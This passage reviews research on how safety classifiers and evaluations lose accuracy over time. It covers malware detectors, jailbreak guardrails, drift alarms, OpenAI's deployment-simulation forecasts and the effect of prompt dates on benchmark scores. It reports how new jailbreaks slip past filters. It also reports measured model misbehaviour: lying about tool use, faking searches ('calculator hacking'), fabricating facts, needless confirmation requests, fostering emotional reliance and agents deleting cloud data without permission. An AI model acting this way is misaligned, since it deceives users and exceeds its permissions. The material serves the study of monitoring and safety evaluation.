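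About 37% of the apps in *LAMDA* are malware, far more than in real use, which raises the F1 scores. The false negative and false alarm rates don't depend on that share. The classifier's false negative rate rose from 1.7% in the same-period test to 51% and then 64%, while its false alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.9% and then 1.3%. A company that judged the detector by complaints about wrongly blocked apps would therefore have thought it was improving.

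The size of the decline depends on the data. When Haque and colleagues repeated the experiment on an older collection covering 2012 to 2018, the score for the same type of classifier fell only from 0.86 to 0.68.

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector stays effective longer if it uses several kinds of evidence. For each of 858,859 apps, they recorded what its files contain, what it does when run in a test environment, and how its functions call one another. The score of a classifier that used only the file contents fell from 0.92 to 0.40 on somewhat later apps and 0.36 on much later ones. Combining kinds of evidence made no real difference on the somewhat later apps, where the score was still 0.40, but raised the score on the much later ones to 0.48. The 0.48 may be optimistic because it comes from the combination that did best in that period, which nobody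 could have identified in advance.

*LAMDA* and *McNdroid* share several authors, and both draw on AndroZoo, the app archive that Pendlebury and colleagues also used. They are good evidence that the decline continues over a decade, but they do not independently confirm how steep it is.

### What it costs to keep up

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector as new malware appears. New examples are easy to collect, but somebody has to label them. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much retraining helps for a given amount of labelling. Each month they added correct labels to the apps the detector was least certain about, then retrained it.

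| Share of new apps labelled each month | Apps labelled in two years | DREBIN's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Retraining DREBIN with about one label a day closed more than half of the gap between no retraining and full retraining. Labelling everything would take about 99 labels a day, more than the 80 that an average company could manage by hand, according to one cited estimate. Even with full monthly retraining, DREBIN scored 0.82, compared with 0.91 on the random split, probably because each month still brought malware that was not in the latest version's training data.

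Researchers also tried letting the detectors set aside doubtful apps for a person to inspect. This raised DREBIN's score to 0.72 but left 10,283 apps to check, while MaMaDroid's score fell slightly to 0.28. An outdated detector can make errors with high confidence, and setting aside doubtful cases does not catch them.

### Do filters for language models age too?

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a language model answer a request it would normally refuse. Many companies screen for jailbreaks with a guardrail, a separate and usually much smaller model that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether guardrails go out of date in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023.

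A filter was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The malware detectors declined much more steeply, but the filter's miss rate still grew more than 25-fold. A certificate issued after the first month, stating that the filter missed fewer than 1% of attacks, would have become false within those nine months.

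Piet and colleagues then retrained the filter every week without any new human labels. The current version labelled the week's prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of harmless prompts caused a false alarm, weekly retraining cut the share of missed attacks over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with the true labels did no better.

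The method worked because jailbreaks changed gradually. Each week's new attacks were similar enough to older ones that the filter caught most of them, and learning from those prepared it for the following week. The method barely helped when the researchers gave the filter only one week of initial training data and retrained it monthly. That filter caught 95.6% of attacks at a 0.3% false alarm rate, compared with 95.5% for a filter that was never updated.

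Retraining the filter on its own labels also failed when only the half of the prompts it was least certain about were used. The filter then caught 97.8% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 98.0% without retraining. In the malware experiments, the least certain examples were the most useful to add, but those examples had correct labels, whereas these labels were the filter's own uncertain predictions.

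Sudden changes in attacks are a bigger problem. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained filter on two types of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one type and 14% of the other. A second system, which judges a suspicious prompt by its effect on a model instead of by its wording, caught 51% and 79%. On the main data, the second system missed 4.1% of successful attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, which was more than the retrained filter missed, but its performance stayed constant over the ten months. The wording of attacks changes faster than their effects, so a filter that looks at effects may need updating less often.

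Real filters could age faster than this one did. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either don't know about the filter or don't try to get around it. Malware authors do try, which may be why their programs drift so much faster. The data also cover only single messages, but an attack can extend over a conversation.

The timing of most of the attacks is partly simulated. The researchers had archived copies of a website where users voted on jailbreaks, but no record of who used each one or when. They generated 3,000 of the 3,900 prompts by sampling ten a day, favouring jailbreaks with many votes or fast-growing support. These prompts use only 76 wordings, each combined with various harmful requests, so a popular wording could keep appearing for months after the filter had learned it. The pattern of change in the attacks over time depends on the assumption that votes reflect use, which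 is plausible but untested.

The test may also have broken the rule that training data must predate test data. The researchers trained their filter in date order, but they built it from Llama 3.2, a language model that Meta released in 2024, after every attack in the data set. Llama's original training text may have included some of those attacks. If so, the unchanged filter had an advantage on the later months, and the performance of a filter built entirely from material available in early 2023 might have declined more.

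The class ratio also matters. Jailbreaks make up about a sixth of the data, far more than in ordinary traffic. If 100 in every million prompts were jailbreaks, a filter with a 0.3% miss rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate would catch nearly all 100, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms.

### Alarms for drift

Retraining a filter every week is expensive, so its owner may prefer to wait for a sign that something has changed. But the owner can't see the error rate, because nobody labels the attacks that the filter lets through. A drift alarm therefore has to measure something that doesn't require labels.

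One way to detect change is to monitor the filter's own scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. An alarm went off if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, exceeded a threshold. The alarm worked in 86.8% of 800 trials, which covered four safety classifiers and five kinds of change. With the 100-score window, it took about 40 prompts on average to go off.

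However, Leong constructed these changes and made them large. The reference sample was harmless and the later prompts were mostly harmful, so the scores were bound to move. Leong acknowledges that the trials measure how well the alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A new jailbreak that the filter scores as harmless might barely move the scores if it arrived among ordinary traffic. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic like that of a real product, unless Leong first recalibrated the alarm on similar traffic.

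Leong also tried to repair the filter's error margins after an alarm, using the weighted form of conformal prediction from the previous section. This requires an estimate of the density ratio, which is how much more common each input has become. For three of the four classifiers, the estimate failed because the estimating program separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every old prompt the minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the data first helped on the one type of change Leong checked, raising coverage by 20.5 and 33 percentage points for two of the classifiers.

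Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained a small add-on that reads a classifier's internal state, rather than its scores, and estimates the probability that the classifier's verdict is wrong. An alarm goes off if the number of probable errors rises above its usual level. The add-on can also reverse a verdict when the estimated probability of error is high.

They simulated drift by leaving ten categories of harmful content out of the add-on's training, then adding each one to the traffic at a slowly rising rate. The alarm detected all ten categories in every run, but by then the new content typically made up 11.5% of the traffic. These experiments give no reason to think the alarm would detect a change affecting one conversation in a thousand, which would be enough to invalidate the certificate in the previous section.

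In a separate set of 100 simulated episodes, Sandoval and Topcu collected labels after each alarm and updated only the add-on. This restored the earlier standard in 79 episodes when labels were tightly limited, and in 87 when only the supply of data limited the labelling. They reserve retraining the classifier itself for episodes that the update can't repair.

### A filter retrained in production

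Evidence from real traffic is scarcer. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guardrail sold by the Chinese company Sangfor, where several of them work. Sangfor deployed one version on March 30, 2026, and over about the next two months found 15 kinds of harmful input that the guardrail handled badly. Staff confirm each new problem and collect at least 30 examples. A group of AI agents then writes about 4,000 training examples, checks them and retrains the guardrail.

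Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six of the 15 problems. The March version had F1 scores between 0.22 and 0.84 on them, and the final version scored between 0.96 and 0.99. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier manual process. The automated process solved 14 of the 15 problems, and staff took over the last one after two failed attempts.

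The researchers picked these six problems because the filter failed on them, so the low starting scores don't measure how fast it aged. Some of the failures may not be due to drift. One of the problems was requests for help with gambling, which people could have sent to a chatbot long before March 2026. If the filter was already weak on gambling when Sangfor released it, the company later discovered a fault that had been there from the start. Live traffic alone can't show whether a failure came from drift or from an existing weakness. To find out, someone would have to run the March version on dated traffic from before and after its release.

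The study shows how little a fixed test suite can reveal about such faults. Ming and colleagues tracked the filter on six public benchmarks. From the March version to the final one, none of those scores changed by more than about three points, while scores on the new problems rose by 14 to 78 points. Anyone comparing the two versions only on the public benchmarks would have thought them nearly equivalent.

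For comparison, the researchers also ran another adaptive filter, which updates itself when prompts look unusual. It failed to detect two new categories of misinformation as drift and never updated, because the prompts looked like ordinary text. In Sangfor's own process, people confirm each problem before retraining. This is slower, but it makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the filter with misleading prompts, a danger for any filter that learns from its own labels.

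Piet and colleagues assumed that the right label for a prompt never changes, so only the mix of prompts drifts in their data. But Sangfor's customers sometimes want to block content that the filter previously had no instructions about. The correct label then changes, and a filter that retrains on its own labels would keep repeating the old one. Only someone who knows the new policy can supply the correct labels. Updating the language model behind a filter can also break it, even if the prompts and the policy stay the same.

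### From detectors to general models

The rule about class ratios applies directly to tests of a general language model. A test suite made up mostly of harmful requests can measure how the model handles them, but not how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The rule about matching periods is easy to break without noticing. If the harmful requests come from a public collection made in 2023 and the harmless ones from this month's traffic, the model might refuse the harmful ones because they resemble well-known test questions. Its refusals would then be weak evidence of how it handles harmful requests written this month.

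Ensuring that all training data predates the test data is harder with large language models. A malware researcher can cheaply train a new detector on apps from 2014 and test it on apps from 2015, but retraining a large language model with an earlier cutoff, only to see how it would have aged, would be extremely expensive. For an existing model, only test material written after its training is certain to be new. This also limits tests of dangerous abilities that split their questions by date.

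A developer can still measure ageing in its older models. If it kept the weights and release-test results of a model released in June 2025, it could run that model on dated prompts from every month since then and plot the failure rate. Pendlebury and colleagues' rules would apply with little change, and the developer could use the record to make predictions about its next model. The DREBIN figures suggest that the record should cover well over nine months before the developer trusts the trend.

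The larger difference is that a detector has one task with one set of labels. An app is either malware or not, and after about a year antivirus programs mostly classify it the same way. A general model writes code, gives medical information, translates letters and operates other software. Each of these tasks needs its own answer key, and some keys expire, as with the eating-disorder helpline. A developer could calculate an AUT for one narrow behaviour, such as refusing to help with fraud, but a good result would not rule out frequent failures elsewhere. Averaging over all behaviours would be worse, because a serious failure in one would hardly change the average.

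The rates of decline don't carry over either. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) reports similar date-ordered tests outside security, on American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews and summaries of scientific papers. The models that were most accurate on data from their own training period tended to lose accuracy fastest. Networks pretrained on large general datasets, and left unchanged except for a small added part, declined more gradually. Language models also learn from very broad data, so they may age more slowly on ordinary requests than DREBIN did on apps. But many people alter prompts to get past a model's refusals, and the portrait results may not apply to those prompts because nobody had altered the portraits to fool a classifier.

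## Forecasting a model's misbehaviour on later traffic

A developer about to replace a chatbot's model already has a large sample of realistic inputs in the conversations people have had with the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used such conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. They studied four successive OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), using only the Thinking versions, which write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer.

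### Replaying old conversations

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
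4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and record its rate in the new replies as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to summarise a contract and then asked whether one clause was legal. The new model receives this exchange, including the old model's summary, and answers the question about the clause. The simulation stops after that reply. In early experiments, simulating several replies in a row didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

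Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly involve misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not intend, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 graded every reply before and after release. If it misses the same failures both times, the forecast can look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates are both too low.

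The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 200,000 with each of the three older models and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. The forecasts therefore cover only part of the models' use, and people who plan to misuse a model may be more likely than others to keep their chats out of such a sample.

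The forecasts also covered a fairly short period. For GPT-5.4, they used conversations from December 11 to January 31 and were checked against actual conversations from March 12 to 26. That gap of six to 15 weeks is much shorter than the nine months from June to March in the earlier example.

### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

OpenAI already tested each new model on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so it can be compared with deployment simulation in 27 cases, nine for each of three releases. In 13 of these cases, the actual rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, deployment simulation predicted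 the right direction for 84% of the changes that large.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. None of the models failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall, and the researchers counted that as an error. This was still a real weakness, because the actual rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, while both models passed every extremism prompt. The test uses prompts that older models failed on, and those failures are weak evidence about where a new model will fail.

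For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

### Predicting the rate

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, which covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three releases. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold. For an actual rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

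The correlation is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulated rates and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the GPT-5.2 rates.

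Whether simulation beats the old rates was the study's main question. The researchers scored each forecast with the formula

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies they graded, and K is the number that showed the misbehaviour. A lower loss is better. Being wrong by a factor of two costs much more for a common kind of misbehaviour than for a rare one.

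Simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher than that of the old rates. It therefore brought no overall gain over assuming that nothing would change. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
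| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very good. The rate more than tripled, and someone relying on the GPT-5.2 rate would have had no warning of the increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted a rate well below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate rose to about three times GPT-5.2's.

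The old rates had a lower average loss than simulation, but a few large errors decided the comparison. Simulation would have had the lower average if fabricated facts and calculator hacking were excluded. Excluding only lying about tools would have widened the gap in favour of the old rates.

Simulation did better where the rate changed a lot. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for three of the other nine. But before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change, only where the forecast differs from the old rate. In the published figures, the two differ at least 1.5-fold for eight kinds of misbehaviour, and the forecast was closer for only four of them.

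The errors also tended to be underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A company that treated these forecasts as upper limits would have badly underestimated the behaviours it most needed to be warned about.

### What the researchers fixed in advance

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcome. The researchers made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards, using data they already had.

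The researchers publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts and their analysis methods on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind, but they came too late to help decide whether to release the model.

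The March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. Their average loss was slightly higher than that of the old rates, and their advantage over estimates based on Challenging Prompts could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did better on both comparisons, and their advantage over the Challenging Prompts estimates was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

The researchers then found that they had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates and had entered the GPT-5.2 rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made simulation look better. After the corrections, simulation no longer beat the old rates on average, and its advantage over Challenging Prompts was only just significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say that this advantage should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing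 the outcomes. Their openness makes the study more credible, but the corrections show how much the result depends on details of the analysis.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people's conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its misbehaviour rate when it continues GPT-5.2 conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate when it continues its own in the simulation, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

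r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the forecast divided by the actual rate. The first factor on the right reflects the change in conversations, since the model and the simulation are the same in both rates. The second reflects the mismatch between the simulation and the real product. The factors can cancel, so if the change in conversations doubles the forecast and the mismatch halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

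For the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, the mismatch mattered more. With a perfect simulation, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation software produced replies differently from the real product, a problem they have since fixed.

That is encouraging, because a developer can improve its simulation. It is also a rare measurement of how much a change in real conversations affects a fixed model. The fivefold allowance in the earlier example would have covered the effect of this change for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour. However, the gap was a few months, with no major change in what the product could do. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden expansion of a model's abilities or tools.

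The GPT-5.4 conversations were later than the GPT-5.2 ones, but they also contained earlier replies by a different model. Some of the 2.5-fold difference may therefore come from the new model's influence on its users rather than the passage of time.

Tools make an accurate simulation harder. A web search repeated two months later may return different pages, and a coding agent may need files that somebody has since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge model saw the real continuation of each task next to a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the model simulating the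 tools had the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

### Changes within a single release

Even for a single model, misbehaviour rates varied from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation while a model was in use was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models.

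This is evidence that a rate measured in one week may not hold in another, even if the weights stay the same. It doesn't isolate drift in what users ask, because OpenAI also revised its system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods. Some of the variation must also be chance. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week, so a kind of misbehaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average.

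The researchers had drawn their old conversations from a long period, to cover more topics and allow for seasonal patterns. They now think using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. That fits the malware research, where older training data differed more from the data the detector later had to classify. But a sample of only recent conversations can miss seasonal topics. One from the last two weeks of December would contain few requests for homework help, which would be common again in January.

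### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

Much older conversations still gave useful forecasts. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, shared by people in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of them. The forecasts based on these replies were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

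Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined this comparison more closely and added two models. They found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real ones on a logarithmic scale. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is too imprecise to certify a model but enough to tell common problems from rare ones. The old conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although their writers had never used a model with that fault. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new fault, provided the fault doesn't depend on anything new in the prompt.

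The forecasts were worst where people's use of chatbots had changed most. Errors were much larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task, because WildChat is mostly short conversations without tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a single greeting.

The difference between 2.44 and 1.75 does not isolate the effect of two or three years of ageing, because WildChat users were volunteers on a different website, and their conversations would probably have differed from ordinary ChatGPT traffic even in 2023. To measure the effect of age alone, OpenAI would have to replay its own conversations from several different years with the same model.

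### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical simulation. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations, and the developer simulates a million. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

or roughly 10%. In nine out of ten such simulations, the developer would see nothing. For a 95% chance of seeing it once, the developer would need about 30 million conversations, by the rule of three. If the model holds ten million conversations a month, the failure will happen about once a month in real use. In its summary of the study, OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

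A developer can measure a rare failure with fewer simulations by concentrating on risky conversations, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations overall, but only in conversations about mixing medicines, which make up 1% of the total. Its rate among those is 1 in 100,000, so simulating a million of them would produce about ten failures. Dividing the measured rate by 100 would then give the rate for all traffic. This works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky and the old conversations contain the kind of input that causes the failure.

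Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 real conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Their search of the real conversations found nothing new. This supports the prediction if the search always finds a behaviour that appears at least ten times, but the researchers have tested it on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking. The search found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 run after that model's release, when the behaviour was already fairly common.

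In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) accepts that some failures will appear only after release and proposes using real users' reactions to find them.

### Later releases and outside checks

OpenAI has since used the method for other models and reported the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the forecasts experimental and warns that they may be inaccurate because both the traffic and the software for processing it change over time.

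Nobody could properly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison with real rates. Building a track record requires keeping the same method until the outcomes arrive, which is difficult for a company that keeps improving its method. At that point, the blind forecasts with a published check were still those for GPT-5.4.

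The simulation itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure how closely the simulation matches the real product, but they don't account for how conversations change between releases. OpenAI also now predicts changes by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels out any bias that affects both equally.

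Coding agents used inside OpenAI provide some further evidence. A simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports increases of similar size when its staff used the model. For the next release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which 34 of Astra's replies were flagged for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI treats this as evidence about use by its own staff, since customers may give the agent different work.

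A model might also behave better in a simulation if it could tell it was in one, but GPT-5.2 classed about 5% of both real and simulated ChatGPT conversations as tests.

Companies besides OpenAI have started to simulate use before release, though not always to forecast failure rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank runs its customer-service agents through simulated conversations, with made-up responses from any tool that would change a customer's records. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty software configuration before they reached customers. Nubank uses the results to choose and improve candidates, and relies on live tests to decide what to deploy. The paper doesn't test whether simulated failure rates match those after release.

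No independent replication of the OpenAI study appears to have been published by December 2026. Anyone can replay WildChat conversations with a new model and publish a forecast, but only the developer has the new model's real conversations with users, which are needed to check the forecast.

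## What changes when only the stated date changes

The week-to-week variation in the OpenAI study had several possible causes. One was the date in the prompt, which is easy to test because a tester can change it and leave everything else the same.

### How the date gets into the prompt

With models that anyone can download, the date usually comes from the chat template. Zahran and colleagues inspected the templates of six such models and found that five read the computer's clock. The template for Llama 3.2, a family of small models from Meta, adds two lines above the user's message, one giving December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff and the other giving the current date. The sixth template, for Llama 3.1, prints July 26, 2024 unless the operator supplies another date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list Llama 3.1 among the models that insert the current date, but it does so only if the surrounding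 software passes that date to the template.

Providers can also add the date on their own servers. Willison (2025) showed in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that OpenAI did this for GPT-5, even when developers wrote their own system prompt. The model gave the correct date when he asked for it, and gave it in French when he added a system prompt that only told it to speak French. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Qwen3, whose template contains no date. When they used the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, it gave the correct date without internet access.

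Some chat applications also insert the time. Open WebUI can fill it in to the second, according to its *Temporal Awareness (Date & Time)*, so a prompt that uses this feature is different every time someone sends it.

Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards and found that none fixes the date in the prompts by default or records it in the results. They also read 16 conference papers that used models whose template reads the date from the clock. Thirteen papers named the type of graphics processor, but none gave the date in the prompts. Knowing when a test ran may not be enough to work out that date. In the Open LLM Leaderboard's logs for one Llama 3.2 model, the prompts give the date as July 26, 2024, although the run took place on September 27.

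### The same questions on different days

Zahran and colleagues tested their six models on 96 items from each of four benchmarks, covering academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), following format instructions (IFEval) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). The models always chose the most probable next word instead of sampling at random. Repeating a run with the same date produced exactly the same text, so any difference between two dates came from the date.

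The comparison covered nine stated dates from 2024 to 2026, which make 36 pairs. For the median combination of model and benchmark, 6.6% of items switched between right and wrong from one date to another. Average scores moved by only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. For example, 20.5% of the programming tasks switched for SmolLM3, a small model, while its score moved by 3.5 points. Changing the date by one day switched 4.3% of items.

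The task in one of these items is to find the values of x that make x² + 1 equal zero in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Llama 3.2 correctly answered 1 when the date in its prompt was February 12, 2025. When the date was February 10, it calculated 1 + 1 as 2, treated 2 as nonzero, and answered that there were no solutions.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models with each day of 2024 as the stated date. The difference between a model's best and worst day was as much as 14 points in mathematics, 7 in programming and 6 on multiple-choice questions. In mathematics, the difference averaged 7.75 points across the nine models.

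These figures are compatible with the 2.3 points in the other study, though they look much larger. If daily scores vary at random and follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 366 days will be about six standard deviations apart. A 14-point gap between them then implies a typical difference of under 3 points between two days picked at random. Nearly all the published differences in mathematics are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the researchers used about 132 of the benchmark's 1,319 problems. On 132 problems, 14 points is 19 answers, and a larger set would probably have given smaller swings.

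Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also checked whether accuracy followed a pattern across dates. Across 27 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, so scores did not generally rise or fall over the year. The models also did not tend to do well or badly on the same dates. Two models were both above or both below their own yearly average on 51% of dates, about what chance would give.

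The answers that changed were mostly ones the model was unsure of. On MMLU, the smaller Llama 3.1 model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% when the answer stayed the same all year, and 42% when it changed with the date. When a model is unsure, a small change to the prompt can change which answer it picks. A longer response gives that small change more chances to affect the answer, because one different word early on can lead to different reasoning. When the researchers asked this model to reason step by step before answering, its scores varied more from date to date.

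### The date compared with batch size

Computers often process several prompts together, and the number in each batch slightly affects how they round their calculations. This can also change a model's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than batch size. In their comparison, which used one Llama 3.1 model and MMLU, they divided the standard deviation of accuracy by its average:

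| What changed | Values tried | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | every day of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Batch size | 8 | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% |
| Type of graphics processor | 3 | 0.48% |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% |

The difference between 0.61% and 0.78% is weak support for their conclusion, because a standard deviation estimated from eight values is itself uncertain by about a quarter. Zahran and colleagues compared the effects of batch size and date across all six of their models. Changing the batch size from 32 to 8 switched 4.2% of items, almost exactly as many as moving the date by one day. Moving between two dates picked at random from the three years switched somewhat more, mainly in the Llama models.

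The two effects are therefore probably about the same size. The match between the date and the wording of the system prompt also suggests that models are sensitive to any small change in that part of the prompt, rather than to dates in particular. In practice, though, a tester can keep the batch size the same, while the date changes every day even if no one alters the setup.

### Hosted models and the "winter break"

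The evidence is less clear for models that run only on a company's servers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on each day from December 3 to 9, 2025, and its scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, varied by up to 4%. They ran every test twice a day and got identical scores, so random variation within a day can't explain the differences. But OpenAI inserts the date itself, so the researchers had to wait a day to change it, and something else about the service might have changed overnight.

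A model's performance can also vary over time for reasons other than the stated date. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. The scores had no upward or downward trend, but they rose and fell in daily and weekly rhythms that covered about 14% of the scale. A date line can't explain a difference between morning and evening on the same day. They suspect, but did not test, that the provider saves computing power at busy times.

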